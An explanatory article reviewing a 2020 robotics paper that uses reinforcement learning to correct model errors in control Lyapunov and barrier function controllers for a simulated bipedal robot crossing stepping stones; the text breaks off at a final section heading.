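# The 2020 paper by Choi, Castañeda, Tomlin and Sreenath on reinforcement learning with control Lyapunov and barrier functions

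## What problem was the paper trying to solve?

*Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* is a robotics paper by Jason Choi, Fernando Castañeda, Claire Tomlin and Koushil Sreenath of the University of California, Berkeley. They released a preprint in April 2020 and published the paper that July in the proceedings of the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. Engineers can often prove that a controller derived from a robot's equations of motion will keep the robot stable and safe, but the proof applies only if the equations describe the robot accurately. Choi and colleagues keep a controller of this kind and use reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a reward signal, to estimate the errors in those equations. In their main test, a simulated two-legged robot whose masses are twice those in the controller's model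 has to step on randomly spaced stones.

### Stability and safety as constraints on the input

The method applies to systems of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state, which for a walking robot lists the positions and velocities of its body and joints, and u is the control input, usually the motor torques. The function f gives the motion with the motors off, and g gives how each torque changes that motion. Such a system is called control-affine because, at any fixed state, dx/dt is linear in u plus a term that does not depend on u. Most robots fit this form because torques enter the equations of motion linearly, even when the dependence on x is complicated.

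To make the state settle at a target, the designer picks a function V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and then applies only inputs that satisfy

dV/dt + cV ≤ 0

for some positive constant c. V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), which forces the state towards the target. V is a control Lyapunov function (CLF) if at every state some input meets the condition. By the chain rule dV/dt equals ∇V·f(x) + ∇V·g(x)u, where ∇V is the gradient of V, so at a known state the condition is one linear inequality in u. Any input on the right side of it will do. Westenbroek, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Min-norm Stabilizing Control Laws for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, give a formula for the smallest. Write a for ∇V·f + cV and b for ∇V·g. Where a is zero or negative, V is already falling fast enough and the motors can stay off; elsewhere the input is −ab/|b|².

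Safety is a weaker demand than convergence, since the state may wander as long as it never leaves a permitted set. Let B be a function that is non-negative exactly on that set. It is a control barrier function (CBF) if some input can always satisfy a condition such as

dB/dt + γB ≥ 0, with γ positive.

B is zero at the edge of the set, so it may not fall any further there. Well inside the set, B may fall, but it must fall more slowly as the system nears the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, a survey that Sreenath co-wrote, trace the condition at the edge to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. They explain that the newer form caught on because earlier versions were stricter than safety needs. Those versions required dB/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, so the system could never move closer to the edge.

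The CBF condition is linear in u for the same reason as the CLF condition. A computer can therefore find the cheapest input that meets both by solving a quadratic program (QP), an optimisation problem with a quadratic cost and linear constraints. The resulting controller, the CBF-CLF-QP, solves this problem at every control step:

minimise |u|² + p·d²
subject to dV/dt + cV ≤ d and dB/dt + γB ≥ 0,

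together with any other limits that are linear in u, such as a maximum torque. Nguyen and Sreenath (2020), in *Robust Safety-Critical Control for Dynamic Robotics*, put the solving time at under a millisecond.

The slack variable d relaxes the CLF constraint when it conflicts with the CBF constraint. Adaptive cruise control is the usual example. The CLF pulls the car towards the speed the driver has set, while the CBF keeps a minimum distance to the car ahead. When the car ahead is slow, no input can satisfy both constraints, so the QP relaxes the CLF constraint at a penalty of p·d², and the car slows down to keep its distance. V may grow while d is positive. Nguyen and Sreenath prove that a continuous system still converges exponentially if the integral of d/V over time stays finite, but the QP does not enforce this condition.

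### Constraints on position, and the auxiliary input

Torques produce accelerations, and this complicates both conditions. Suppose B measures how far a foot is from the edge of the region it must stay in. The first derivative of B contains velocities but no torques, so the torques the QP chooses don't affect the condition dB/dt + γB ≥ 0. Torques appear only in the second derivative. The relative degree is the number of times a function must be differentiated before the input appears, and it is two for constraints on position.

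Nguyen and Sreenath proposed the exponential CBF in 2016 to deal with such cases. For relative degree two it imposes

d²B/dt² + (p₁ + p₂)·dB/dt + p₁p₂·B ≥ 0, with p₁ and p₂ positive.

To see why this protects B, let ν = dB/dt + p₁B. The inequality becomes dν/dt + p₂ν ≥ 0, so ν stays non-negative if it starts that way. Since ν ≥ 0 is the first-order barrier condition on B, B stays non-negative too. Physically, the requirement on the starting value of ν means that the foot must not already be heading for the edge too fast to stop. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, later gave a more general construction.

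CBFs suit walking on stepping stones, where a robot that misses a foothold by a few centimetres can fall. But landing on the stone is a condition on the end of the step, and a CBF constraint has to hold at every instant. The survey by Ames and colleagues describes a solution. The designer draws two circles and requires the swinging foot to stay inside one and outside the other. The region between them meets the ground on the stone, so a foot that stays in that region has to land there.

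Finding a CLF for a walking robot is the harder job, because no general recipe produces V for a set of strongly coupled nonlinear equations. Choi and colleagues get one through input-output linearisation. They take as outputs y the differences between the robot's actuated joint angles and the angles in a walking gait computed beforehand. The second derivative of y has the form b(x) + A(x)u. Setting u = A(x)⁻¹(−b(x) + μ) cancels the nonlinear terms and leaves

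d²y/dt² = μ.

The auxiliary input μ is the desired acceleration of the outputs. For a linear system like this one, solving a standard matrix equation gives V as a quadratic function of y and dy/dt. The QP then optimizes over μ instead of u, and the same formula converts the resulting μ into torques.

Driving the outputs y to zero does not determine the whole motion, because RABBIT, the planar five-link robot in the simulations, has seven degrees of freedom and only four motors, at the hips and knees. The designer has to choose a gait for which the remaining, uncontrolled motion is stable by itself. Each footfall also makes the state jump, so the Lyapunov function V has to shrink fast enough within a step to offset the increase from the impact.

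### What a wrong model does to the guarantees

All of this assumes that the designer knows f and g, the functions that govern the plant (the real robot, or the simulation that stands in for it). In practice, the designer has a nominal model, with functions f̃ and g̃ based on estimated masses, lengths and inertias. The QP computes dV/dt and dB/dt from this model, so the constraints it enforces differ from those that the plant's true dynamics would give.

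A one-dimensional example shows how model error can make the controller fail. Suppose the nominal model is dx/dt = x + u, with V = x² and c = 1. The smallest input that meets the CLF condition is u = −1.5x, and V decays on the model. If the real plant responds half as strongly to its motor, so that dx/dt = x + 0.5u, the same input gives dx/dt = 0.25x. The state then moves away from the target, even though the input satisfies the QP's constraint, computed from the nominal model, at every step. A factor of one half arises when a rigid robot's masses and inertias are all double those in the model. Gravity and the inertial forces double too, so f is unchanged, but each torque accelerates the robot half as much.

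For the walking robot the cancellation of the nonlinear terms is no longer exact, and the outputs follow

d²y/dt² = μ + Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x)μ.

Nguyen and Sreenath point out that with a non-zero Δ₁ the desired motion is no longer an equilibrium, and that Δ₂ can make the system unstable. Both errors also affect the CLF condition. The true dV/dt is the nominal value plus an unknown term, plus a second unknown term multiplied by μ. The highest derivative of B has the same kind of error. These unknowns depend on the state but not on the input, so a QP with good estimates of them could account for them and keep its constraints linear. Choi and colleagues train the alpha and beta terms to provide these estimates.

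Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019) observe in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* that when dB/dt contains unknown terms, nobody can check whether a given input meets the barrier condition for safety. According to *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, a disturbed system still stays inside a relaxed version of the safe set. That may be enough for a car that follows slightly too closely, but not for a walking robot whose foot lands slightly beside a stepping stone.

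### Earlier remedies

One response was to adapt the controller while the robot is operating. Nguyen and Sreenath (2015), in *L1 adaptive control for bipedal robots*, used the behaviour of an ideal CLF-based QP as a reference and continually adjusted the input to bring the robot back to it. L1 adaptive control passes its adjustments through a low-pass filter, which *Adaptive Force-based Control for Legged Robots* (2020) credits with separating adaptation from robustness and keeping the control inputs smooth. Nguyen and Sreenath reported exponential stability for a model of RABBIT at several levels of model uncertainty, but the method failed in a later comparison by Choi and colleagues.

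In *Optimal Robust Control for Bipedal Robots* (2015), Nguyen and Sreenath also tried planning for the worst case. The designer sets bounds on the unknown terms, and the QP must satisfy its constraints for every error within those bounds. Because V is a single number, the worst case reduces to two linear inequalities, one for each end of the range of the error that multiplies the input. They had RABBIT track its gait with its masses and inertias increased by up to 200 per cent, and in 2016 they extended the approach to the CBF-CLF-QP.

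The bounds are hard to choose. In the one-dimensional example, a designer who allows for a motor between half and one and a half times its nominal strength gets u = −3x. This works for the weak plant, but it uses twice the necessary effort if the model was right. If the bound is wide enough to include a motor with no effect, no input passes the test. If it is too narrow, the guarantee no longer holds. Nguyen and Sreenath concede in their 2020 account that they have no principled way to choose these numbers. Choi and colleagues likewise argue that adaptive and robust methods often use the wrong size for the adaptation or the uncertainty.

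Learning from data offered a way to replace the guessed bound with a measurement. In *Episodic Learning with Control Lyapunov Functions for Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2019), Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues ran a simulated Segway, compared the observed rate of change of V with the nominal prediction, and fitted the difference by supervised learning. They fed the fit back into the QP, collected new data with the improved controller, and repeated the cycle. The repetition matters because a new controller takes the system into states that the old data do not cover. They learned only the error in dV/dt, which is all the QP needs. That error has one component for each input plus one more, whereas the number of components in the error of the full equations of motion grows with the size of the robot. For the Segway, this cut the number of learned functions from four to two.

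Like Choi and colleagues, they assume that a CLF designed on the nominal model is still a CLF for the plant. In December 2019 Taylor and colleagues applied the method to the error in dB/dt and tested it in simulation and on a physical Segway. They preferred it to a worst-case CBF, which they thought could be overly conservative. However, each of the two papers corrects only one kind of constraint.

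A group at Berkeley that included Tomlin was meanwhile applying reinforcement learning to the linearisation step. Westenbroek, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Feedback Linearization for Uncertain Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, added learned terms to the linearising controller and penalised the gap between the commanded output derivative and the one measured on the plant. They didn't need an accurate model, but they did need to know that model and plant had the same relative degree. Castañeda, Wulfman and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Input-Output Linearizing Controllers for Bipedal Robots via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to RABBIT. With the plant's masses and inertias at three times the model's values, about an hour of training produced a stable walk. Training converged only if the original controller could complete a significant part of a step before the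 robot fell. Castañeda and colleagues ended by suggesting a similar approach for CLF-based controllers, which the July paper develops. Correcting the linearisation is not enough for safety, because a CBF depends on the robot's full dynamics and not just on the chosen outputs, so its error remains.

Other researchers had modelled the unknown dynamics with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that attaches a margin of error to each prediction. Choi and colleagues say this makes the learned model easier to analyse but can scale poorly with the number of state variables, and RABBIT has 14. Nguyen and Sreenath add that some of this work treats only f as uncertain and assumes g is known exactly. When the model has the robot's masses wrong, that assumption ignores the resulting error in g.

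The novelty Choi and colleagues claim is the scope of their method, in which a single reinforcement-learning process estimates the errors in the CLF constraint, the CBF constraints and any other constraint that is linear in the input and depends on the dynamics. For a walking robot, that last group includes limits on the contact forces, because the standing foot can push on the ground but not pull, and it slips if the sideways force is too large for the available friction. A QP that uses the wrong masses calculates these forces incorrectly too. By early 2020, the separate pieces were largely in place. Taylor and colleagues had corrected individual constraints, and Westenbroek and colleagues had developed the training method. But a robot crossing stepping stones has to keep its balance, hit the stone and avoid slipping with the same torques. If only one of those constraints is corrected, the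 QP still trades it off against others that are wrong.

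## How does the method learn the errors in the constraints?

Choi and colleagues correct every constraint in the QP the same way, which works because the model error enters each one in the same form.

### Where the error enters

The nominal model converts the desired acceleration μ into torques by the formula u = Ã⁻¹(−b̃ + μ), where the tildes mark nominal quantities. On the plant the outputs obey d²y/dt² = b + Au. Substituting the first formula into the second gives the two errors in d²y/dt² = μ + Δ₁ + Δ₂μ:

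Δ₁ = b − AÃ⁻¹b̃ and Δ₂ = AÃ⁻¹ − I,

with I the identity matrix. Both are zero if the model is right. If the robot has twice the modelled masses, b equals b̃ and A is half of Ã, so the outputs follow d²y/dt² = b/2 + μ/2. Half of the commanded acceleration is missing, and half of the nonlinear term remains.

To see what this does to the CLF, stack y and dy/dt into one vector η. Then V = ηᵀPη for a fixed matrix P, and the accelerations enter dV/dt through the term 2ηᵀPG·d²y/dt², where G is a constant matrix that places them in the lower half of dη/dt. On the plant, therefore,

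dV/dt = nominal dV/dt + Δ₁ᵛ(x) + Δ₂ᵛ(x)μ,

with Δ₁ᵛ = 2ηᵀPGΔ₁ and Δ₂ᵛ = 2ηᵀPGΔ₂. For RABBIT, Δ₁ and Δ₂ have 20 entries between them. Δ₁ᵛ is a single number and Δ₂ᵛ a row of four, so the CLF constraint needs only five.

The barriers restrict the position of the swinging foot. Their first derivative depends on joint positions and velocities but not on masses, so it is correct in the nominal model. The second derivative contains accelerations, and its true value is the nominal value plus Δ₁ᵇ(x) + Δ₂ᵇ(x)μ. The forces under the standing foot are also linear in the torques. If ζ(x, μ) ≤ 0 expresses a limit on friction or on the normal force, the true ζ is the nominal ζ plus Δ₁ᶜ(x) + Δ₂ᶜ(x)μ.

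For each constraint the network outputs a β that estimates the first error term and an α that estimates the second. Adding these to the nominal constraints gives the RL-CBF-CLF-QP:

minimise |μ|² + p·d²

subject to

nominal dV/dt + βᵛ + αᵛμ + cV ≤ d

nominal d²B/dt² + βᵇ + αᵇμ + (p₁ + p₂)·dB/dt + p₁p₂·B ≥ 0

nominal ζ + βᶜ + αᶜμ ≤ 0,

with one line of the second kind for each barrier and one of the third for each force limit. The constraints are still linear in μ. The stepping-stone controller has one CLF, two barriers and two force limits, which makes 25 numbers for the network to produce. Because the barriers move with each new stone, the network also takes the stone's position as an input.

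Only the CLF constraint contains the slack variable d. A bad correction to that constraint slows convergence or lets V grow for a while. A bad correction to any of the other constraints can make the foot miss the stone or leave the QP with no solution.

### Two ways to restore stability

For stability alone, Choi and colleagues compare two methods. They call the first IO-RL + CLF-QP, and it builds on the linearisation work of Westenbroek and colleagues. It leaves the CLF constraint untouched and repairs the output dynamics instead. The controller adds a learned torque Ã⁻¹(Mμ + m) to the nominal torque, where the network supplies the matrix M and the vector m. (The paper calls these alpha and beta too, although they change the input and do not estimate an error.) The outputs then follow

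d²y/dt² = μ + [Δ₁ + (I + Δ₂)m] + [Δ₂ + (I + Δ₂)M]μ.

The reward is −|d²y/dt² − μ|², which is highest when the two brackets cancel out. For the robot with doubled masses, the solution is M = I and m = −b̃, which doubles the torque. With this correction, the nominal dV/dt is also the true one, and the ordinary CLF-QP works. Older adaptive methods estimate A from data and have to keep the estimate invertible at all times. Westenbroek and colleagues point out that the controller here inverts only the fixed nominal matrix, so a poor guess during training cannot cause a division by zero.

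The second method, RL-CLF-QP, leaves the errors in the output dynamics uncorrected and instead corrects the CLF constraint with βᵛ and αᵛ. When the masses are doubled, the correct αᵛ cancels half of the nominal coefficient of μ, so the QP returns a larger μ. This method does not depend on the linearisation, and Choi and colleagues note that the same correction would work for a CLF on the full nonlinear dynamics.

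Only correcting the constraints also works for barriers. V is a function of the outputs and their rates, so dV/dt is correct when the output dynamics are. A barrier on the foot's position also depends on the angle of the torso, which no motor controls directly. The torso's acceleration still follows the plant's unknown dynamics even when all four outputs accelerate as commanded. Doubling every mass is an exception, because doubling the torques then restores every acceleration, including the torso's. Adding weight to the torso alone changes the mass distribution, and rescaling the torques cannot undo that.

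### What one measurement reveals

The network has to learn two terms, but an experiment measures only their combined effect. For example, a cart is rolling downhill exactly at its speed limit vmax, with the input u in place of μ. If B = vmax − v, then B = 0 and the barrier condition is dB/dt ≥ 0. The nominal model is dv/dt = 2 + u, but the plant is dv/dt = 3 + u/2, in metres per second squared, because the slope is steeper than the model assumes and the brakes are half as strong.

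The nominal QP brakes with u = −2, which would hold the speed constant if the model were right. On the plant the cart still gains 2 m/s². The true dB/dt is −3 − u/2 and the nominal one is −2 − u, so the error is −1 + 0.5u. The correct values are therefore β = −1 and α = 0.5, but the controller doesn't know this. It has measured a total error of −2 at u = −2, which tells it only that

β − 2α = −2.

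Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation and so fit the measurement exactly, but they lead to very different behaviour. With β = −2 and α = 0, the corrected QP gives u = −4, which brakes the cart, but the cart still accelerates at 1 m/s². With β = 0 and α = 1, the input drops out of the constraint, which becomes −2 ≥ 0, so the QP has no solution. With β = 1 and α = 1.5, the coefficient of u changes sign and the QP gives u = 2, which accelerates the cart downhill.

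A second measurement at u = −4 gives a total error of −3, so β − 4α = −3. Subtracting one equation from the other gives α = 0.5, and then β = −1. The corrected constraint is −3 − 0.5u ≥ 0, so the QP brakes with u = −6, which holds the speed. A controller that started with the wrong guess of β = −2 and α = 0 would apply u = −4 by itself, so the second measurement doesn't need a separate experiment.

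A few months after the conference, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems* that only the total of the two error terms can be measured, which is an obstacle to learning each term separately by supervised learning. If the input never varies in the data, infinitely many solutions fit equally well. The inputs must therefore vary enough to reveal every unknown, a condition control engineers call persistency of excitation.

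Learning the errors is harder for a walking robot than for the cart. The robot's μ has four components, so each constraint has five unknowns, and finding them takes at least five sufficiently different inputs at the same state. But the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the learner has to use measurements from nearby states. Taylor, Dorobantu and colleagues (2020) bound the resulting uncertainty in *Towards Robust Data-Driven Control Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems with Actuation Uncertainty*. If the error terms change with the state at no more than known rates L₁ and L₂, a measurement at state xᵢ with input uᵢ determines the total error for the same input at state x to within (L₁ + L₂|uᵢ|)·|x − xᵢ|, a margin that grows with the distance between the states and the size of the input. But they argue that a controller doesn't need to know fully how the inputs act, because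 only the part of the input that changes V or B affects the constraint. They report good performance from data that cover the states densely and vary the input in selected directions.

Westenbroek and colleagues had varied the auxiliary input during training by drawing it at random from a ball around zero. They prove that the best parameters are then unique if the learned terms are weighted sums of fixed, linearly independent functions. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights.

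### The training loop

Choi and colleagues vary the inputs by adding random noise to μ. They train in a simulator of the heavier robot, whose dynamics serve as the plant's true dynamics. At each control step the network takes the state and outputs its corrections, and the QP solves for μ. The program then adds noise, converts the result to torques with the nominal formula and applies them for one time step. Because the noise is added after the QP, the applied input can violate the constraints that the QP enforced. A fall does no damage in a simulator, but this kind of exploration would need more care on a real robot.

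After the time step the program measures the actual rate of change of V as

(V(t + Δt) − V(t)) / Δt.

V is a known function of the measured state, so calculating it takes no knowledge of the plant's masses. The program needs the second derivative of each barrier B. It can calculate dB/dt directly from the joint positions and velocities, so it needs only one numerical difference. The limits on contact forces involve no time derivative. A simulator provides those forces, but a real robot would need a sensor or an estimator at its feet.

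The program then compares each measured value with the corrected estimate for the applied input. The reward at that step is

R = −wᵛ·(error in dV/dt)² − Σwᵇ·(error in d²B/dt²)² − Σwᶜ·(error in ζ)² − failure penalty.

The sums run over the barriers and the force limits, and the penalty applies when the robot's pose counts as a failure. The designer chooses the weights w, which matter because the errors come in different units and a constraint with a small weight has little effect on what the network learns. Training maximises the total reward over an episode, averaged over random starting states and noise.

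Estimating rates from numerical differences magnifies sensor noise. Choi and colleagues use a time step of 0.01 seconds, so an error in one reading of V shifts the measured rate by 100 times as much. They acknowledge that this could cause trouble on hardware, but cite a test in which Westenbroek and colleagues estimated accelerations in the same way on a real Baxter robot arm. After 104 minutes of training, the arm followed its commanded joint angles much more closely, though some error remained. The test is encouraging about noise, but the arm was bolted down, had a motor at every joint, and had no safety constraint to satisfy.

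The learning algorithm is deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues developed for actions that can take any value in a range (*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, 2015). DDPG trains two networks. The actor maps a state to an action, and the critic estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. The algorithm adjusts the critic so that its estimate matches the reward just received plus its own estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate.

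Two techniques keep this process from diverging. The algorithm stores past steps in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it, because consecutive steps are too similar to serve as independent data. It also computes the critic's targets from slowly updated copies of both networks, so the targets do not jump whenever the networks change. Lillicrap and colleagues found that the algorithm learned very poorly without these copies in many of their test environments.

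In Choi and colleagues' version, the "action" is the set of corrections α and β, not the torques. The QP and the robot are both part of the learning algorithm's environment, so DDPG can train the network without differentiating through the QP.

### Is this a reinforcement-learning problem?

Apart from the failure penalty, every term in the reward is a squared prediction error, the same loss that ordinary regression minimises. The correct total is available one time step after each prediction, so a supervised learner could compute exactly how to change α and β to reduce the error. DDPG instead has to estimate this direction from a critic that it must also learn.

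Choi and colleagues give two reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. It improves the QP's feasibility and performance gradually, so the robot explores more and more of the states that matter, and it puts the errors of all constraints into a single learning process. Supervised learning can offer both benefits. The supervised method that Taylor and colleagues proposed for CLFs is just as gradual, because it runs in repeated cycles. In their later method for barriers, they also blend the new controller with the original one and raise the new controller's share as their trust in the learned model grows. A regression can cover several constraints in a single process by adding up their losses, just as a reward can. In 2021, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues did something close to this in *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, where they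 measure the total errors in dV/dt and dB/dt by the same kind of numerical difference and treat both as supervised learning problems.

Because DDPG maximises reward over a whole episode, reinforcement learning can also account for a correction's later effects. It can favour corrections that keep the robot upright over ones that fit the latest measurement slightly better. That may help early in training, when a robot that falls at once produces little useful data. However, the final α and β may not be the most accurate estimates available, because a correction can also increase reward by steering the robot towards states where prediction is easy. Choi and colleagues do not test a supervised version, and they call the choice between the two an open question.

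### What the method assumes

The derivation requires the plant and the nominal model to have the same relative degree. Westenbroek and colleagues consider this a mild requirement for robots, since an engineer knows that torques produce accelerations even without knowing how large the accelerations will be.

RL-CLF-QP also needs the CLF designed on the nominal model to be a CLF for the plant. In their CLF paper, Taylor and colleagues show that equal relative degree is enough for this when the CLF comes from input-output linearisation, because some input, computed from the true b and A, would give the plant's outputs the same linear dynamics as the model's. But their argument allows inputs of any size, which real motors can't produce. If the cart's brakes could reach only u = −5, the nominal model could still hold the speed limit with u = −2, but the plant would need u = −6 and could not. Even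 with perfect estimates of α and β, the QP would then have no solution.

The cart's constraint is a barrier, and barriers need the same assumption. Choi and colleagues state it only for the CLF, but Castañeda and colleagues state it for both functions in the 2021 paper. Choi and colleagues accept that a CLF from a badly wrong model may not be valid for the plant, in which case their method would fail.

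Even when these assumptions hold, the method does not bound the error that remains in α and β after training. Suppose the corrected estimate of dB/dt never exceeds the true value by more than some amount e. The plant then satisfies dB/dt + γB ≥ −e, so B can fall below zero but never below −e/γ. A designer who knew e could add it to the constraint as a safety margin, but training does not supply it. A high reward means that the squared errors were small on average along the paths the robot took, and one large error at a footfall hardly changes that average. In their November 2020 paper, Castañeda and colleagues say that the reliability of neural-network predictions is often difficult to verify, and they use Gaussian processes instead.

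## What did the simulations show, and what did the reviewers question?

Training does not bound the remaining errors in α and β, so the evidence for the method comes from how the trained controllers perform. Choi and colleagues tested them only in simulation, on a model of RABBIT.

### RABBIT and the training runs

Several French laboratories began work on the real RABBIT in 1997. In *RABBIT*, Chevallereau, Abba and colleagues (2003) describe a machine with two thighs, two shins and a torso for carrying a load. It has no feet and walks on the tips of its shins, so "foot" here means the tip of a shin. A bar from a central column keeps it from falling sideways. Because the ankles have no motors, gravity alone turns the robot about its standing foot, and the hip and knee motors can influence this only by changing the robot's posture.

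RABBIT normally weighs 32 kg. In the main tests, every link of the simulated robot has twice its normal mass and inertia, so the robot weighs 64 kg, while the nominal model is still based on 32 kg. Each motor can supply at most 200 Nm. The controllers follow the same precomputed gait on every terrain, with 35 cm steps. The tests also include a motor lag, absent in training, with a time constant of 0.004 seconds.

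The neural network has two hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. For the stepping stones, its 15 inputs are the 14 state variables and the position of the stone, and its outputs are the 25 corrections. An episode covers up to ten walking steps and takes about 34 seconds on a desktop processor. Choi and colleagues trained IO-RL + CLF-QP for 110 episodes, RL-CLF-QP for 79 and the full RL-CBF-CLF-QP for 133, or between 45 and 75 minutes each at that rate. Training is probably this quick because the network only corrects an existing controller instead of learning to walk from scratch. The figures describe one trained network per controller, so they don't show how often training succeeds.

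### Flat ground

The flat-ground test lasted ten steps and covered only stability. Choi and colleagues also checked the friction ratio, which is the sideways force on the standing foot divided by the vertical force. They assumed the foot would slip if this ratio exceeded 0.8. In another test, they returned RABBIT to its normal mass and put a weight on its torso, which introduced a model error the networks had not been trained on.

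| Controller | Ten steps with doubled masses | Friction ratio | Heaviest torso load |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-QP (nominal) | Fails | – | – |
| L1-CLF-QP | Fails | – | – |
| IO-RL + CLF-QP | Walks | Exceeds 0.8 | 53 kg |
| RL-CLF-QP | Walks | Stays below 0.8 | 72 kg |

Both learned controllers clearly improve on the nominal one. RL-CLF-QP looks like the better of the two, but its friction result is partly luck, because none of these controllers includes the friction limit as a constraint. In the April preprint, RL-CLF-QP exceeded the limit for 0.013 seconds when the robot carried 32 kg.

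The failure of L1-CLF-QP is harder to interpret. In the preprint, the robot walked twenty steps under the same method with the same doubled masses, although it exceeded the friction limit on several steps. L1 control relies on a large enough adaptation gain, and a baseline whose result changes this much between versions is probably sensitive to such settings. The July result is therefore weak evidence against L1 control in general. Choi and colleagues also leave out a natural comparison, the worst-case controller that Nguyen and Sreenath had already tested on RABBIT.

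Ten steps are also too few to establish that a walk is stable. Castañeda and colleagues had simulated 200 steps with their linearising controller and calculated how much of a small disturbance remains from one step to the next. The largest factor was 0.83, so small disturbances die out.

### Stepping stones

On the stepping stones, the controller receives the position of the next stone at the start of each step. The near edge of the stone lies at a distance l_min from the standing foot, and the far edge 5 cm beyond that. The swinging foot has to land in between. Choi and colleagues use the two-circle construction to turn this into barriers. If F is the position of the swinging foot, and the outer and inner circles have centres O₁ and O₂ and radii R₁ and R₂, the barriers are

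B₁ = R₁ − |F − O₁| and B₂ = |F − O₂| − R₂.

B₁ keeps the foot from overshooting the stone, and B₂ keeps it from falling short. The two conditions are stricter than necessary, because a foot could leave the region between the circles mid-swing and still land on the stone.

In both training and testing, l_min followed a normal distribution with a mean of 35 cm and a standard deviation of 2 cm, truncated to between 30 and 40 cm. The precomputed gait also has 35 cm steps, so a robot that reproduced it perfectly would land on only about half of the stones. For the rest, the barriers have to make the foot deviate from the gait that the CLF drives the robot toward.

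In the run that Choi and colleagues show, the RL-CBF-CLF-QP landed on all 20 stones and stayed within the friction limit. The nominal CBF-CLF-QP, which also had friction constraints, broke the step-length limit after an average of 5.6 steps (±4.64) over ten runs. This gap is too large to be a fluke of a single run. If the risk of failure were equal and independent at every step, a controller that failed on one step in six would complete 20 steps less than once in 30 attempts. But one run is not enough to show that the learned controller is reliable, because a controller that failed on one step in 30 would still complete 20 steps about half the time.

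Choi and colleagues also drew l_min uniformly from wider ranges, for ten steps at a time. The controller handled distances from 31 to 42 cm, compared with 30 to 40 cm in training. Although the range changed little, this test was harder because a uniform distribution produces far more stones near the extremes.

### The lower limit on the torso load

The oddest result comes from testing the full controller on a robot of normal mass with a weight on its torso. Choi and colleagues report that the controller satisfies the safety and friction constraints for loads between 43 and 72 kg. An upper limit is unsurprising, but the lower limit is odd because a robot that can carry 43 kg across stepping stones should also be able to carry 20 kg.

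One explanation is that the network's inputs include the state and the stone's position but not the load. At any given state, the network therefore produces the same corrections whether the robot carries 70 kg or nothing, and those corrections suit a robot much heavier than the nominal model. A heavy load makes the robot resemble the one in training. With no load, the nominal model is correct apart from the motor lag, so the ordinary CBF-CLF-QP needs almost no correction and the learned terms only introduce an error. This is an inference that Choi and colleagues did not test, but it would mean that the controller has learned a fixed compensation for one heavy robot. They write that their controllers "adapt" to the torso weight, but the network does not change after training.

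Castañeda and colleagues got a similar result when they changed the gait instead of the load. Their trained controller could indefinitely follow a gait close to the one used in training, but not a noticeably different one.

### When the nominal model is too wrong

Choi and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that the nominal controller must run for a significant part of a walking step without failing, as in the earlier work on linearisation. They tested this by making the plant lighter than the model. At 0.7 times the modelled mass, the nominal controller failed after one step, but this gave the network enough data, and the trained controller worked. At half the modelled mass, the nominal controller failed in 0.06 seconds, and learning failed too. With a control step of 0.01 seconds, each attempt yielded about six measurements, all from the start of a walking step.

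The method could control a robot with twice the modelled mass, so it tolerates a robot that is heavier than modelled better than one that is lighter. This is probably because a heavier robot responds sluggishly to each torque, while one with half the modelled mass accelerates twice as much as expected. Westenbroek and colleagues found a more gradual dependence on model accuracy in a simulated quadrotor, where worse initial models led to worse controllers after the same amount of training.

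Choi and colleagues concluded that learning should deal mainly with effects that are difficult to model, and that the nominal model should cover whatever engineers can easily identify. By that standard, doubling every mass is an unambitious test, because a robot's mass is easy to measure. Joint friction or link bending would be a better reason to use a neural network. Reviewer 2 asked about both, along with damping, motor losses and a plant with half the modelled mass. The results for lighter plants answer the question about mass. Choi and colleagues mention tests with joint friction, damping and link bending but give no figures, so readers cannot tell how large an error the controller withstood. The main tests include motor lag, which is a delay rather than a loss of power, so they answer only part of the question about motors.

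### Friction, contact and tracking

The conference published three anonymous reviews with the paper by Choi and colleagues, all favourable. Reviewer 1 found the derivation and application convincing and asked only for a tidier bibliography. The other two reviewers raised technical questions.

Reviewer 3 noticed that in some simulations the robot exceeded the friction limit and kept walking, whereas a real robot might slip and fall. The reviewer also asked how the simulator models contact with the ground, which the paper does not describe. The companion paper by Castañeda and colleagues treats the standing foot as a fixed pivot and each footfall as an instantaneous impact. If the stepping-stone simulations do the same, the robot kept walking because the simulator calculates whatever force is needed to hold the foot in place, even if no real floor could supply it. Chevallereau and colleagues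 explain that the fixed-pivot model is valid only while the vertical force points upwards and the friction ratio stays below its limit. Beyond that limit the foot slips, and the simulation needs different equations. They consider the rigid model best for designing controllers but recommend a softer contact model for checking that a controller does not depend on the assumption of rigid contact.

This weakens the flat-ground result for IO-RL + CLF-QP, which exceeded the friction limit. It weakens the stepping-stone result less, because the friction limit is one of the corrected constraints there and the measured ratio stayed below it.

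Reviewer 3 also asked why RL-CLF-QP tracked the gait less accurately than the L1 controller. In the published test, L1-CLF-QP fails, so the two controllers' accuracy can no longer be compared and the question has no direct answer. A possible cause is that the correct values of αᵛ and βᵛ are proportional to the tracking error and shrink to zero as the robot approaches its gait, while the network's errors may not. Close to the gait, those errors can be larger than the values the network is estimating, and the QP then relies on poor estimates to determine which way to push.

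The same reviewer questioned a step in the derivation of IO-RL + CLF-QP, where the nominal and true versions of the matrix A seemed to cancel. They do not cancel, and the paper's equation includes the resulting factor, I + Δ₂.

### Noise and the lack of hardware tests

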